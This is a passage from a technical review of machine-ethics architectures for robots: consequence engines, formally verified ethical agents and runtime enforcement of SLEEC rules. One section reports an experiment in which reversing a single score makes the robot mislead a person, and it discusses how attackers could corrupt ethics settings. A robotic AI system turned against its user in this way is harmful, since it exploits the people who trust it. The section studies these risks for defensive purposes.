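| 4. Human safety and obedience | As in 3, but the human orders the robot to go to B. | Stopped the human first, then obeyed |

In another version of the fourth experiment, A was safe and B was dangerous. The robot left the human alone and went to B as ordered.

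The robot followed the intended ranking of the laws throughout, but the second experiment is a weak test of obedience. The spoken command had already changed the controller's target to B. It had also removed the robot's safety from the total, so A and B got the same score and the layer did not intervene. If the controller had ignored the command, the layer would not have corrected it.

In their 2017 version, Vanderelst and Winfield score obedience directly, with 1 for following an order, −1 for disregarding it and 0 if there is no order. The layer ignores this score if the human would come to harm. They also changed the condition for overriding the controller to require that the best candidate beat the next best by at least 0.2. Taken literally, this would stop the layer from acting when two ways to save someone are equally good.

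When Vanderelst and Winfield added a second human to the preprint's experiments, they got a result they had not foreseen. The two proxy humans walked towards different dangerous places at different speeds, and the layer added their safety scores together. The robot saved the slower one, who was further from danger, because the layer selects the single action with the best outcome and doesn't plan a second rescue. A reasonable strategy would be to stop the one closer to danger first and then try to reach the other.

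Vanderelst and Winfield suggest that formal verification could detect such behaviour in advance. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield had already applied it to the consequence engine in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015). But verification could detect the behaviour only if someone had first thought to specify which of two people the robot should save.

### What simple motion prediction leaves out

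The layer uses a very simple model of a human, which assumes that the person walks in a straight line to one of two places and stops within half a metre of the robot. The experimenters programmed the proxy human to behave almost exactly like this. The trials therefore show that the layer can choose well when its model is right, but they don't show how well it chooses otherwise. Real people change direction, notice dangers for themselves and walk around robots that are in their way.

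The conditions were favourable in other ways too. Overhead cameras tracked both robots, and the layer already had the location of the danger. The ethical robot could move at about 8 centimetres per second and the proxy human at 3. The layer checked once per second, and a person walking normally covers more than a metre in that time.

Winfield (2018), in *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind*, describes one experiment in which simple prediction worked well and another in which it sometimes failed. In the first, a robot with a consequence engine had to get down a corridor past five robots that moved about with only basic obstacle avoidance. Winfield compares these five to people looking at their phones. The robot with the consequence engine predicted that each of them would keep its speed and direction unless something was in the way. It travelled slightly further than a robot that only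 reacted to obstacles, but the chance of another robot coming within its safety radius fell to zero.

In the second experiment, two robots with consequence engines approached each other. They passed without difficulty in four of five runs. In the remaining run, each predicted that the other would go straight, and both turned into each other's way. They did a brief "dance", as pedestrians sometimes do, before getting past. Straight-line prediction is therefore less reliable when the other agent is reacting to the robot, and a person will usually react to a robot that walks up to stop them.

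Predicting a person's motion also doesn't reveal what they know or want. A maintenance worker may have a good reason to approach a dangerous machine, but the layer would treat this as an emergency. In some experiments Winfield describes, the robot could call out "danger!" If the proxy human replied "ok, understood", the robot changed its model of the human from "irresponsible" to "responsible" and let the proxy human continue. This gives people some say over the risks they take, although the reply doesn't prove that they understood which danger the robot meant.

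Vanderelst and Winfield acknowledge that the model of the human may be the hardest part of the layer to build, but they argue that it only needs to be as complex as the robot and its job. Some robots already have such models, including shopping assistants that predict when to approach a customer and a nursing robot that estimates a patient's comfort while lifting her. But each predicts one narrow thing. A home robot would need to predict many kinds of harm, and some, such as embarrassment, have no location to measure a distance from.

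### Turning the robot against its user

A robot that can predict what will harm someone can also use the prediction to cause harm. Vanderelst and Winfield (2018), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, tested how little they would have to change a robot to make it do this. They imagine a robot called Walter whose owner is playing a shell game, guessing which cup hides a ball. Walter has X-ray vision and points to the right cup.

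In the laboratory version, two NAO robots moved around an arena with two large buttons on the floor. The experimenters told the ethical robot which button was correct, while the proxy human chose without knowing. The ethical robot had five candidate actions: do nothing, go to the left or right button, or point to either one. It predicted the human's path from the direction the human was moving, and assumed the human would always go to a button the robot pointed to. The layer used the same formula for $q_{i,e}$ and $q_{i,h}$ as before, but measured the distances from the incorrect button.

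The experimenters then changed the single line of code that combines the two scores. They ran each version three times with the human starting towards the correct button and three times towards the incorrect one.

| Version | Total score | Human starts towards the correct button | Human starts towards the incorrect button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | $q_{i,h}$ | Robot does nothing | Robot points to the correct button, and the human switches |
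| Competitive | $q_{i,e}$ | Robot goes to the correct button and blocks the human | Robot goes to the correct button, and the human presses the incorrect one |
| Aggressive | $-q_{i,h}$ | Robot points to the incorrect button, and the human switches | Robot does nothing, and the human presses the incorrect one |

Putting a minus sign in front of the human's score is enough to make the robot aggressive. If the human is heading for the incorrect button, doing nothing gives a human score of 0.076, while pointing to the correct button gives a score close to 1. The ethical version therefore points. In the aggressive version the scores become −0.076 and about −1, so the robot does nothing and the human loses, although the robot gains nothing from this.

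### Do ethical robots increase the risk?

Vanderelst and Winfield call the result "hardly surprising". Reversing the sign of a score will reverse the behaviour of any program that chooses actions by that score, including a route planner designed to avoid pedestrians. The 18 runs show that someone who can already edit the code of this kind of layer can easily corrupt it. They don't show how hard it would be to get that access. The experiments also did not test whether a similar robot without an ethical layer would be harder to turn against people, and the claim that ethical robots increase risk depends on that comparison.

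Vanderelst and Winfield accept that hackers can also attack robots without explicit ethics, but think those robots would be much harder to turn into weapons. They argue that a small number of rules control an explicitly ethical robot's behaviour, so an attacker only needs to change those. This is plausible for a robot that would otherwise have no model of people, but less convincing for driverless cars, their main example. A car has to predict where pedestrians will go to avoid hitting them, and an attacker could use that prediction even if the car had no ethical layer. Having few rules in one place also helps defenders, who have less code to protect and check.

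The risk also depends on what the layer can make the robot do. If someone reversed Arkin's governor, it would let forbidden actions through, but only those the controller had proposed. The Ethical Layer can generate its own candidate actions and force the controller to carry them out. It needs this power to rescue people, but it would also let a corrupted layer start harmful actions that the controller would never have proposed.

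The aggressive robot's success also relied on trust, since the experimenters had programmed the proxy human to follow its advice every time. A real player would probably stop listening after losing a few games. In other settings, a single piece of bad advice could cause harm, for example if a care robot pointed to the wrong medicine.

### Safeguards and their limits

Vanderelst and Winfield consider three ways a robot's ethics could be corrupted. In one, a manufacturer secretly builds in unethical behaviour to exploit its customers, much as Volkswagen cheated on diesel emissions. They see no technical solution, but think that fear of a damaged reputation would discourage it and that standards such as BS 8611, a British guide to the ethical design of robots, would help.

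Users or support engineers could also choose harmful settings, by mistake or on purpose. The best protection, they suggest, is to hard-code the ethics so that neither group can change them. But this would remove much of the adaptability they had earlier listed as an advantage of a separate layer.

They regard hacking as the most serious risk, since an attacker might change the ethics settings of a whole fleet of driverless cars at once. Manufacturers could encrypt these settings, or require each robot to authenticate them with a secure server before using them. Neither measure would probably stop an attacker prepared to steal the keys.

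It is also unclear what a robot should do if authentication fails. In the 2018 paper, it carries on without its explicit ethics. In the earlier preprint, *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2016), it shuts down. An attacker could exploit either response by blocking the connection to the server, which would remove the ethical rules from every robot in the first case and stop the whole fleet in the second. A car on a motorway also can't safely shut down on the spot.

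Authentication also protects only the robot's rules, not the information it applies them to. If the experimenters had told the ethical robot that the incorrect button was the correct one, it would have sent the human to the incorrect button, as the aggressive version did, even though its rules would have passed every check.

Vanderelst and Winfield conclude that engineering alone can't guarantee the security of ethical robots, and that regulation and legislation are also necessary. They describe robots as tools and hold that people are always responsible for what robots do. The two versions of their paper differ on whether anyone should build ethical robots. In 2016, they still supported building them, but warned that without legislation such robots would increase the risk of misuse. In 2018, they wrote that even with strong governance, the risks raised serious doubts about putting ethical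 decision making into real safety-critical robots such as driverless cars.

The experiments were the same in both versions, so the change came from a new judgement about the risks, not new results. In *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* (Robohub, 2018), Winfield wrote that two years earlier he had thought the benefits outweighed the risks, but he was no longer sure. His doubts apply only to explicitly ethical robots. On his blog, Winfield (2018) insisted that designers must still make all robots implicitly ethical by minimising the likelihood of ethical harm. A hacker could not undo some of these measures, such as a weak arm motor, but could change a speed limit set in software.

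## Ranking plans by ethical principle and proving the ranking is followed

Vanderelst and Winfield found out only by running their robot that it would save the person in less danger. Trials can't cover every situation, so Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and colleagues at the University of Liverpool wrote a machine's ethical reasoning as a small program with explicit rules, then used software to check every way the program could run.

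The main example in *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, by Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, is an unmanned aircraft that needs certification before it can operate among people. Authorities assume that a human pilot will break the Rules of the Air if that is the only way to save a life, but they can't assume this of a computer. The paper therefore treats such behaviour as a requirement that engineers can write down and check.

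### An agent that chooses between plans

The aircraft's controller has two parts. The lower part consists of continuous control procedures, such as those that steer the aircraft along a route. Conventional aircraft have these too, and certification authorities know how to assess them. Above them is an "agent", a program that makes the high-level decisions. It uses three kinds of data:

- *beliefs*, which are its stored information about the aircraft and its surroundings, and may be incomplete or wrong;
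- *desires*, which are its long-term goals;
- *intentions*, which are the goals it is currently pursuing.

Programmers call this a BDI agent, after the initials. They also give it plans, each with a trigger, a condition and a list of steps. A plan for the package robot might be triggered by the goal of entering a room, apply only if the robot believes the door is shut, and consist of opening the door and driving through.

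The group built a programming language called Ethan that adds ethical reasoning to such an agent. It treats the agent's ordinary plans as ethical and already verified by engineers against the Rules of the Air. If no plan applies, or all those that do have failed, the agent gets new ones from an external planner. The planner labels each new plan with the ethical principles it risks breaking, and the agent chooses the least unethical.

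Unlike Arkin's governor, an Ethan agent can break a principle if every alternative is worse. Its ethical rules are built into the controller and affect which plan it chooses, so no separate component vetoes the result. But the agent doesn't search for alternatives while an ordinary plan still applies and seems to be working, even if that plan has become harmful.

### The ethical policy

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues developed the idea into a theoretical framework in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (2016). Dennis and Fisher restate its two main definitions in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024). An ethical principle $E\varphi$ means that the agent considers it unethical to cause or allow $\varphi$ to be false. An ethical policy is a pair $\langle \mathbb{E}, \geq \rangle$, where $\mathbb{E}$ is a finite set of principles and $\geq$ orders them by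 how unethical it is to break each one. The order is total, so the agent can compare any two principles, though some may tie. In the group's example, harming people is worst, followed by harming animals, damaging the aircraft and damaging property.

These principles are too general to apply directly. For example, moving ten metres to the left might endanger people when the aircraft is on the ground but be harmless in the air. The designers therefore write concrete versions for each phase of flight and rank them, with higher numbers for worse violations.

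The agent compares plans by their worst violations first. Let $n_k(p)$ be the number of principles of rank $k$ that plan $p$ risks breaking. The group's definition amounts to finding the highest rank at which two plans differ,

$$k^*=\max\{k : n_k(p)\neq n_k(q)\},$$

and preferring $p$ if $n_{k^*}(p)<n_{k^*}(q)$. If the plans don't differ at any rank, they are equally ethical.

One violation of rank 4 therefore outweighs any number of lower-ranked violations. The rule also ignores how likely or how severe a violation would be. If the planner labels a plan as risking hitting someone, however remote the risk, the agent will prefer a plan that is certain to destroy valuable property.

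### Three ways off a runway

The group based its scenarios on discussions with a retired Royal Air Force navigator and a private pilot. In one, the unmanned aircraft is lining up for take-off when its brakes fail. A manned aircraft is crossing the runway ahead, there are runway lights on both sides, and a member of staff has wandered onto the right-hand side. The planner returns three plans.

| Plan | Principles at risk (rank) | Worst rank |
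|---|---|---|
| Turn left | Do not damage own aircraft (1); do not hit airport hardware (2) | 2 |
| Turn right | Do not damage own aircraft (1); do not hit people (3) | 3 |
| Continue straight on | Do not hit a manned aircraft (4) | 4 |

The agent turns left. Continuing straight on would break only one principle, but it is the most serious of the four.

In another scenario, the aircraft is low on fuel and can't find a safe place to land. The agent rejects a field with people in it because landing there risks a violation of rank 5. Landing on an empty public road or in a field with power lines risks damage to critical infrastructure, which has rank 4. The agent chooses the road because landing in the field with power lines also risks a collision with objects on the ground, which has rank 3.

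### Checking every case

The group checked its agents with a model checker, which tries all possible inputs, whereas an ordinary test runs a program on only a few. Wherever the outside world could do more than one thing, the checker follows one possibility to the end, then goes back and follows the next. If a required property $\varphi$ fails anywhere, the checker can produce the sequence of events that led to the failure. If $\varphi$ never fails, it holds for the whole model $M$, written $M \models \varphi$.

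This is practical only if there are few enough states to check. A program that depends on three yes-or-no facts has eight combinations, and one that depends on thirty has more than a billion. The group reduces the number of states by checking only the agent. The checker supplies the beliefs the agent might receive, so the group doesn't need a detailed model of the sensors or the weather.

The 2013 version of this work checked a scenario in which another aircraft approaches head-on. The agent turns right, as the Rules of the Air require, but the intruder keeps coming. The planner then offers three more plans. Turning left breaks the turn-right rule (rank 2). Returning to base risks hitting an aircraft (rank 4). An emergency landing also risks hitting an aircraft, as well as hitting objects on the ground (rank 3) and breaking the 500-foot rule on low flying (rank 2). The agent turns left and,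 if that fails, returns to base.

The intruder could appear or disappear at any time, so the checker covered every order in which the plans might succeed or fail. Dennis and colleagues proved four properties, one for each principle. Together, these properties show that if the chosen plan breaks a principle, every plan not yet tried breaks one that is at least as serious. Each proof covered 54 states and took 21 to 25 seconds on a desktop computer.

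These four properties are weaker than the selection rule. An agent that chose the emergency landing over returning to base would satisfy all of them, because both plans risk hitting an aircraft. The group notes that more properties of the same kind can establish that the agent always chooses the most ethical plan. The 2016 article reports a proof that the agent does so "to the best of its beliefs".

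### Verifying the consequence engine

*Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* applied the same method to Winfield's consequence engine, which simulates each possible action before choosing one. The model checker needed a finite world, so the team rebuilt the experiment on a five-by-five grid with a hole in the middle. At each step, the robot could move to any square, and each of two humans had a 50 percent chance of moving towards the hole.

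The team proved that the robot always reached its goal, but could not prove that the humans never fell into the hole, because the hole was sometimes between the robot and the person. The team did prove a narrower property for each human: if the robot believed that the person was in danger and that it had a safe path to them, the robot never came to believe that the person had fallen in.

A second tool calculated that the first human never fell in but the second did 71.9 percent of the time. The robot always began by moving to the far corner, the safe square closest to its goal, which left the hole between it and the second human. The narrower property was still true because the robot had no safe path by the time it detected the danger, so that property does not guarantee a rescue.

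The team also checked the engine on its own. The checker gave it four possible actions, each with any combination of four outcomes: a human in the hole, the robot in the hole, a human in a collision, or the robot in a collision. That makes 65,536 cases. In every case, the engine chose an action that it predicted would put a human in the hole only if it predicted the same for all the other actions. Similar proofs for the other outcomes confirmed that the engine followed the intended order of priorities.

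These results apply to a new version of the engine, which the team wrote in a language suited to verification. The e-puck robots had run a Python program that added up weighted scores, and nobody had proved anything about it.

### What the proofs leave open

The proofs establish that the agent follows its policy, but not that the policy is right or that the labels on the plans match the world.

The runway example illustrates the difference. Its published program listing reverses the ranks, with 4 for damaging the agent's own aircraft and 1 for hitting a manned one. This is probably a slip, since the ranks in the text lead to the choice the group describes. But under the selection rule, an agent with the ranks in the listing would continue straight towards the manned aircraft, and model checking would still show that it had followed its policy.

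People could also disagree with the intended ranks, which treat hitting a manned aircraft as worse than hitting a member of staff on foot. An aircraft may carry many people, but a slow collision on a taxiway might injure none of them, while a member of staff who was hit could be killed.

Like the assertions in Arkin's governor, the labels can be wrong even if the policy is right. In the prototype, the group wrote the plans and labels in advance for each scenario, so the proofs did not test them. Fisher (2015) acknowledged in a talk that verifying the agent shows what the system tries to do and why, but not what it actually does.

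Model checking can provide some evidence that the policy's ranking gives the intended results in particular cases, but people must first decide what those results should be. In the 2016 work, the group considered an emergency landing with up to four sites: an empty field, an empty road, a field with power lines and a field with people in it. The checker tried every combination of available sites and confirmed, for example, that the aircraft would land on the road only if there was no empty field.

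### Fixed priorities and single actions

The team that verified the consequence engine acknowledged that its language was simple. The priorities admit no exceptions. If people's safety ranks above the robot's, the robot can't move slightly too close to someone even to avoid being destroyed. The language also can't express context, so an outcome counts as equally bad in all circumstances. The team expected this to cause problems in homes, where privacy can conflict with a duty to report. Designers also have to supply the priorities, because the engine can't work them out from first principles.

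Prediction covers only one action at a time, so it can miss harm caused by later actions. The package robot might avoid a person by turning into a narrow side passage where every later move would hit somebody else. *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2019) addresses this kind of problem by extending ethical principles for single actions to whole plans.

Ethan distinguishes contexts, but it relies on the designers knowing all of them and on the aircraft being in only one at a time. If two contexts overlapped, each context's ranking might include principles missing from the other's, and the agent could not compare them. Dennis and colleagues also left open whether their method would scale to larger systems.

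### A planner and an ethical black box

Bremner and colleagues brought the proof closer to a working robot. They wrote a library for programming BDI agents in Python, which is widely used in robotics, and a tool that automatically translates an agent's rules for the model checker. They put the agent in a separate ethical layer between the robot's tasks and its actions.

Their agent compares tasks first by how far they leave the human from danger, then by how well they fulfil an order, and then by how far they leave the robot from danger. Each comparison matters only if the tasks tie on the ones before it. The Ethical Layer added up scores instead. Comparing tasks in order makes choices easier for people to follow and gives the model checker far fewer cases than arbitrary numerical scores would. Two tasks tie if both are good enough, so the thresholds for "good enough" are ethical choices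 too. A high threshold for the robot's own safety, for instance, makes it more likely to protect itself.

The proactive planner runs only if every task from the controller would leave the human too close to danger. It predicts the human's path, finds the earliest point where the robot could intercept them, and adds two more points further along that path. Bremner and colleagues acknowledge that this method suits their experiment but would not generalise well.

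The ethical black box keeps time-stamped records of where the robots are, which tasks the layer considered and how each task scored. It also records the agent's beliefs and the rules it applied. The team argues that sensor data alone are not enough, because an investigator needs to follow the reasoning from the data to the decision. Some cars already have data recorders, but their makers have let only their own experts see the data. The team wants outsiders to have access.

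Four of the five experiments repeated Vanderelst and Winfield's tests with NAO robots and produced the same results. The team presents one trial of each, which it describes as representative.

The logs made it possible to reconstruct each decision. In one rescue, the robot compared five destinations. Three would have let the human get too close to danger, and the robot chose whichever of the other two was safer for itself. It had misjudged the travel times and met the human from the side, but it replanned about once a second and still arrived in time.

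The fifth experiment added a rule to allow for such errors. If the human was still far from danger, the robot should prefer the interception point where it would wait longest. With this rule, the robot reached the human's path in time to block it, but the two met much closer to the danger. The team had also cut the danger thresholds from 1.5 metres to 1 metre so that the rule would work in a small arena.

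### How quickly the proofs grow

Bremner and colleagues then checked three properties, one for each of Asimov's laws. For the second law, for example, they checked that the robot would choose a task that left it further from its ordered destination only if the alternative put the human in more danger.

| Tasks compared | Assumptions about the inputs | States | Time for each property |
|---|---|---|---|
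| 2 | None | 1,192 | 43 to 52 seconds |
| 3 | None | Too many to finish | Stopped after a week |
| 3 | Comparisons are consistent | 1,708,076 | 64 to 76 hours |

"Consistent" means, among other things, that if task A is safer than B and B is safer than C, then A is safer than C. Without this assumption, the checker quickly found cases in which no task was best and the agent chose nothing. The assumption is reasonable for distances. The team suggests that a monitor could check the assumption while the robot runs and react if it doesn't hold.

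Adding a third task multiplied the number of states by more than 1,400, even with the assumption. The team considers three tasks sufficient because the planner adds three, but in the rescue experiments the agent compared five, including the controller's own two. A proof for three tasks doesn't necessarily cover a case where one of the controller's tasks is the least bad option. The team also checked a translated model of the agent, while the robot ran the Python code. The team believes this is the first formally verified ethical robot, "in a simple laboratory test scenario".

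### The house that would not evacuate

If the proofs leave the choice of policy open, the people affected could be asked to approve the rules, which are written out explicitly, so in principle anyone can read them. Dennis and Fisher use a mistake from their own work to argue that this isn't enough.

The designers programmed a smart home to follow the principle of double effect, which comes from Catholic theology and applies to actions with both good and bad consequences. Such an action is acceptable only if the bad consequence is neither intended nor the means to the good one, and the good outweighs the bad. In the scenario, there is a fire at night, and the home can turn on the lights and tell everyone to leave. The designers gave the lights a value of −1, because they use electricity, and people's safety a value of +10.

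The total is +9, yet the home rejected the evacuation plan. The program counts one thing as a cause of another if the second would not have happened without the first. Nobody could have seen to leave without the lights, so the lights were a cause of their safety. Because the lights had a negative value, the plan used a bad consequence as the means to a good one, which the principle forbids. A negative value closer to zero would not have changed the result, because this condition depends only on whether the value is negative.

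The designers had missed this, and Dennis and Fisher think that many people asked to approve the rules would miss it too. The developers couldn't agree on how to fix it. They now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a further consequence of the lights being on. The lights would then both let people see the door and use electricity, so the bad consequence would no longer be the means to the good one.

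Dennis and Fisher propose two kinds of check. The first tests whether the program implements the chosen theory correctly, for instance by always choosing the least bad option. Mermet's *Formal Verification of Ethical Properties in Multiagent Systems* addresses a similar problem by deriving provable properties from an ethical rule that ranks conflicting moral rules. The second kind of check tests the rules themselves against scenarios with an agreed answer, such as that the home must evacuate in a fire, by day or night. The smart home could pass the first check, since it applied the principle of double effect as written, but it would fail the second.

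They suggest the second kind could also be useful for machines that learn their users' values. Such a machine could store what it learned as explicit rules, recheck them against standard scenarios after each change, and raise an alert if a user's preferences conflicted with widely accepted ethics.

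## Enforcing rules with exceptions while the robot runs

The smart home's designers had to work out how one general principle would apply to every situation, and they got the fire wrong. A SLEEC (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural) rule covers only one kind of event, such as a patient asking for food between meals, and lists its own exceptions. *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (Townsend, Paterson and colleagues, 2022) introduced these rules and a method for deriving them. Other researchers have since built tools that check the rules for mistakes, and a system that enforces them while a robot works.

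### From a principle to a rule

Townsend and colleagues use the example of a robot that helps people get dressed at home. Its developers write the rules in five stages with users, carers, lawyers, ethicists and others.

1. They choose the principles that matter for this robot in this setting, drawing on moral philosophy, law, professional codes and local customs. They don't rank the principles in general.
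2. They find a practical stand-in, or "proxy", for each principle and match it to something the robot can do. Consent is a proxy for autonomy, for example, and the robot can obtain it through voice recognition. This gives them a first set of simple rules.
3. They look for ways in which each rule could damage one of the principles.
4. If two principles conflict, they decide which matters more in that situation and write an exception.
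5. They check the extended rule for new problems and go back to stage 3 if they find any.

One simple rule is that the robot opens the curtains when the user tells it to, which respects the user's autonomy. But if the user is undressed, this would violate their privacy, so the group adds an exception in which the robot keeps the curtains closed and explains why. The refusal might upset the user, so a second exception has the robot open the curtains if the user is highly distressed. The second exception is debatable, because a person with dementia who is undressed and very upset may need more protection from being seen.

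People do all of this weighing before the robot is switched on. While it runs, the robot only has to check whether the user is undressed or distressed.

Townsend and colleagues don't expect any list of exceptions to be complete. They suggest stopping when another round of looking for exceptions would add nothing useful. They also class SLEEC rules as "nonfunctional requirements", the category engineers use for security and performance. This classification is relevant to the dispute over whether such rules are more than ordinary requirements.

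### How one exception overrides another

The word "unless" is less precise than it looks. If Ana attends a meeting unless she is in Rome, she might still join remotely from Rome. Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2023), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, use this example to argue that "unless" only settles what happens when the exception does not apply. A SLEEC rule therefore adds "in which case" to settle the rest. The rule starts with a triggering condition $C_0$ and a default response $O_0$, joined by "when" and "then". Each "unless" introduces an exception with its own condition and required response: $C_1$ and $O_1$ for the first exception, $C_2$ and $O_2$ for the second. Troquard and colleagues translate a rule with two exceptions into three statements:

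$$
\begin{aligned}
C_0 \land \neg C_1 &\rightarrow O_0\\
C_0 \land C_1 \land \neg C_2 &\rightarrow O_1\\
C_0 \land C_1 \land C_2 &\rightarrow O_2
\end{aligned}
$$

A later exception overrides an earlier one, but it applies only if the conditions for all the earlier ones are also met. This restriction makes no difference to the curtain rule, because the robot opens the curtains by default for a user who is distressed but dressed.

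It does make a difference in De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, which presents a system named SLEEC@run.time. The system uses the same logic to control a humanoid robot that helps diabetes patients with diet and exercise in a rehabilitation centre. One of its rules applies during training sessions whenever the patient is not exercising:

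- By default, the robot waits one minute and then shows the next exercise.
- If the patient did fewer repetitions than expected, it encourages them instead.
- If it has already encouraged them, it uses its screen to ask how they want to continue.
- If the exercises have caused physical problems, it tells the patient that the session is suspended and alerts a nurse.

Suppose a patient stops after six of ten repetitions because she is bored. The first exception holds and the second doesn't, so the robot encourages her. If she still doesn't continue, both exceptions hold, and the robot asks, for example, whether she would like to rest or have some water.

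Now suppose she stops after six because her knee hurts. The third exception covers this, but it counts only if the second exception holds, and the second doesn't hold because the robot has not encouraged her yet. So the robot encourages her to continue. It suspends the session and alerts the nurse only when it next evaluates the rule.

De Sanctis and colleagues chose this order so that the robot would avoid unnecessary interruptions and distinguish a lack of motivation from a physical problem. That explains why the robot first encourages the patient when she stops early, but not what happens if she completes all ten repetitions and then her knee starts to hurt. In that case the first exception fails, so the robot waits a minute and shows her the next exercise.

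Other SLEEC researchers resolve exceptions differently. In *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026), the outermost exception decides. This most naturally means that the last exception whose condition holds applies, whether or not the earlier ones hold. The same rule gives different results under the two approaches.

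| Patient's situation | Each exception needs the earlier ones | Last true exception decides |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped early, no pain, not yet encouraged | Encourage | Encourage |
| Stopped early, in pain, not yet encouraged | Encourage | Suspend and alert nurse |
| Stopped early, in pain, already encouraged | Suspend and alert nurse | Suspend and alert nurse |
| Finished, in pain, not yet encouraged | Show next exercise after a minute | Suspend and alert nurse |

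Troquard and colleagues mention in a footnote that the exceptions could be grouped differently. A nurse who approved the rule in plain English would probably assume that pain always stops the session, and would have no reason to ask which grouping the programmers had used.

### Finding faulty rules before deployment

Two reasonable rules can be impossible to obey together. Calinescu and colleagues give the example of a care robot for people with mild cognitive and physical impairments. One rule requires the robot to call emergency support within two minutes of a smoke alarm. Another requires it to call within four minutes of finding the user on the floor. The second rule has an exception: if the user doesn't agree to the call, the robot must not call for four minutes. Suppose the robot finds the user on the floor, the user doesn't agree to a call, and a smoke alarm goes off one minute after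 the robot found the user. The first rule requires a call by the third minute, but the second forbids one until the fourth.

The SLEEC-TK toolkit finds such conflicts automatically. It translates the rules into a model of timed events and uses a model checker to compare the rules in pairs. It also detects when a rule is redundant because obeying another rule always satisfies it. For example, a rule to call within four minutes of a smoke alarm would be redundant if the robot already had to call within two.

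Calinescu and colleagues suggest resolving the conflict by shortening the ban on calling to one minute. This works in the example, but it weakens the user's refusal when there is no fire, because the rule then forbids the call for only a minute. An exception for smoke alarms would have kept the longer ban.

A second tool, LEGOS-SLEEC, analyses the whole set of rules at once. Its users list behaviour the robot must avoid and functions it must still be able to perform. The tool reports the rules as insufficient if they allow the unwanted behaviour and as over-restrictive if they prevent the required functions. The fall rule turned out to be over-restrictive because an unconscious person can't agree to a call, so the robot could never call for help for them. The fix was to ban calling without agreement only when the user is responsive. The robot then needs a way to tell whether the user is responsive,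 such as asking "Are you okay?" and checking for a reaction.

*Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) reports a conflict over consent that the same tool found. A system was tracking a patient's vital signs outdoors when a new consent profile took effect that no longer allowed this. The controller could not respect the patient's consent without stopping, which would have defeated the purpose of the monitoring.

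Developers can also check a model of the robot's design against the rules. In one faulty design, the robot was slow to abandon its cooking errand after the user fell. The checker produced a sequence of events in which the robot called for help after the four-minute limit. Calinescu and colleagues hold that developers should cancel the project if they can't find a workable combination of rules and capabilities, and they consider cancelling a good outcome in that case.

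### The enforcement loop

Checking the rules in advance doesn't make a robot follow them. SLEEC@run.time makes the robot follow them through runtime enforcement, which means watching a system while it operates and changing its behaviour when it would otherwise break a rule. The rules first become an abstract state machine, a formal model that a computer can execute one step at a time. The system then repeats the following loop.

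1. A monitor collects data from the robot's sensors and converts them into the conditions used in the rules. A reading of 26 degrees or more, for example, becomes "the room is too warm".
2. When a condition changes, a component called the enforcer sends the new values to the rule model.
3. The model evaluates the rules and returns any obligations that apply. In this system, an obligation is a specific response the robot must make, such as alerting the nurse, and it can include a delay or a deadline.
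4. An executor translates each obligation into tasks and sends them to the robot's own controller.
5. The controller carries out these tasks ahead of anything it had already planned. It must first reach a stable state in which it can safely change what it is doing, so a robot handing somebody a tray would finish doing so.

SLEEC@run.time can require the robot to act, whereas Arkin's governor can only suppress actions. Unlike Vanderelst and Winfield's layer, it doesn't predict consequences. Its conditions mostly describe the patient, the room and what the robot has already done, rather than what the controller is about to do. It therefore can't stop a harmful action unless somebody has written a rule that applies.

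The rules are separate from the controller, so developers can add or remove them by uploading a new model while the robot is running. Vanderelst and Winfield wanted this adaptability from a separate layer, but it also helps an attacker change the robot's behaviour.

Conditions in the model are either true or false, so the robot treats a room at 25.9 degrees differently from one at 26. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (Assadi and Inverardi, 2026) proposes representing SLEEC rules in fuzzy logic, which allows a condition to be partly true. This would suit a condition like "highly distressed", but people would still have to decide how much distress is enough to open the curtains.

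### The nine rules and the four experts

De Sanctis and colleagues wrote nine rules for the rehabilitation robot. For example, it should greet patients in their own language and close the door if they care about privacy. It may share medical data only with authorised people and with the patient's consent. At mealtimes, it should gently wake a sleeping patient unless the patient is in REM sleep.

Two members of the team checked the rules by interviewing four experts one at a time, revising the rules between interviews. The experts generally considered the rules correct and suggested several changes. One proposed a new rule for patients who complain of tiredness while exercising. Another helped refine the rule for patients who want the door closed in a room that is too warm. Under the refined rule, the robot asks for permission to leave the door open.

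The experts also disagreed about why the robot should withhold medical data when a patient has not consented. Two thought this protected the patient's autonomy, while a third regarded it as a legal requirement. The team adopted the third expert's view. The robot behaves the same way under both views, so the disagreement affected only the explanation attached to the rule.

All four experts were computing researchers who had published on SLEEC methods. They were qualified to find unclear conditions and missing exceptions, but a physiotherapist would know more about when it is safe to encourage a patient who has stopped. Patients could have said whether they wanted a robot to encourage them at all. Townsend and colleagues' method calls for consulting both users and health practitioners.

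### What 750 correct answers show

The team then tested whether the system enforced its rules correctly. They generated 750 test cases with random values for the conditions and worked out the expected obligations from the rules. A test program on a TurtleBot 4, a small wheeled robot, supplied the conditions in place of real perception and recorded the response. The enforcement software ran on a separate workstation connected by Wi-Fi. The response matched the expected one in all 750 cases.

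This is good evidence that the team translated the rules correctly and that the components pass information to each other without errors. The tests don't show whether the rules are right, because the expected answers came from the rules themselves. If a test case described a patient who had stopped early in pain and had not yet been encouraged, the expected answer was to encourage her, so a robot that immediately alerted the nurse would have failed.

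The tests also left out errors in perception. The real robot would count repetitions with a camera. If it counted ten when the patient had done six, the system would correctly apply the rule for a patient who had finished. If she was in pain, it would then show her the next exercise. Arkin's governor has the same weakness when its assertions are wrong.

De Sanctis and colleagues conclude that the system always returned to the "ethics-respectful" region, the set of acceptable states. But they define this region as the situations in which no rule is triggered, assuming the rules are complete, so a robot with bad rules could also return to it every time. The simulated patients also didn't react to the robot, so the tests could not show whether encouraging someone made them exercise or made them angry. The 750 runs limit how low an error rate the tests can establish, but even many more clean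 runs would leave these questions open.

### How long enforcement takes

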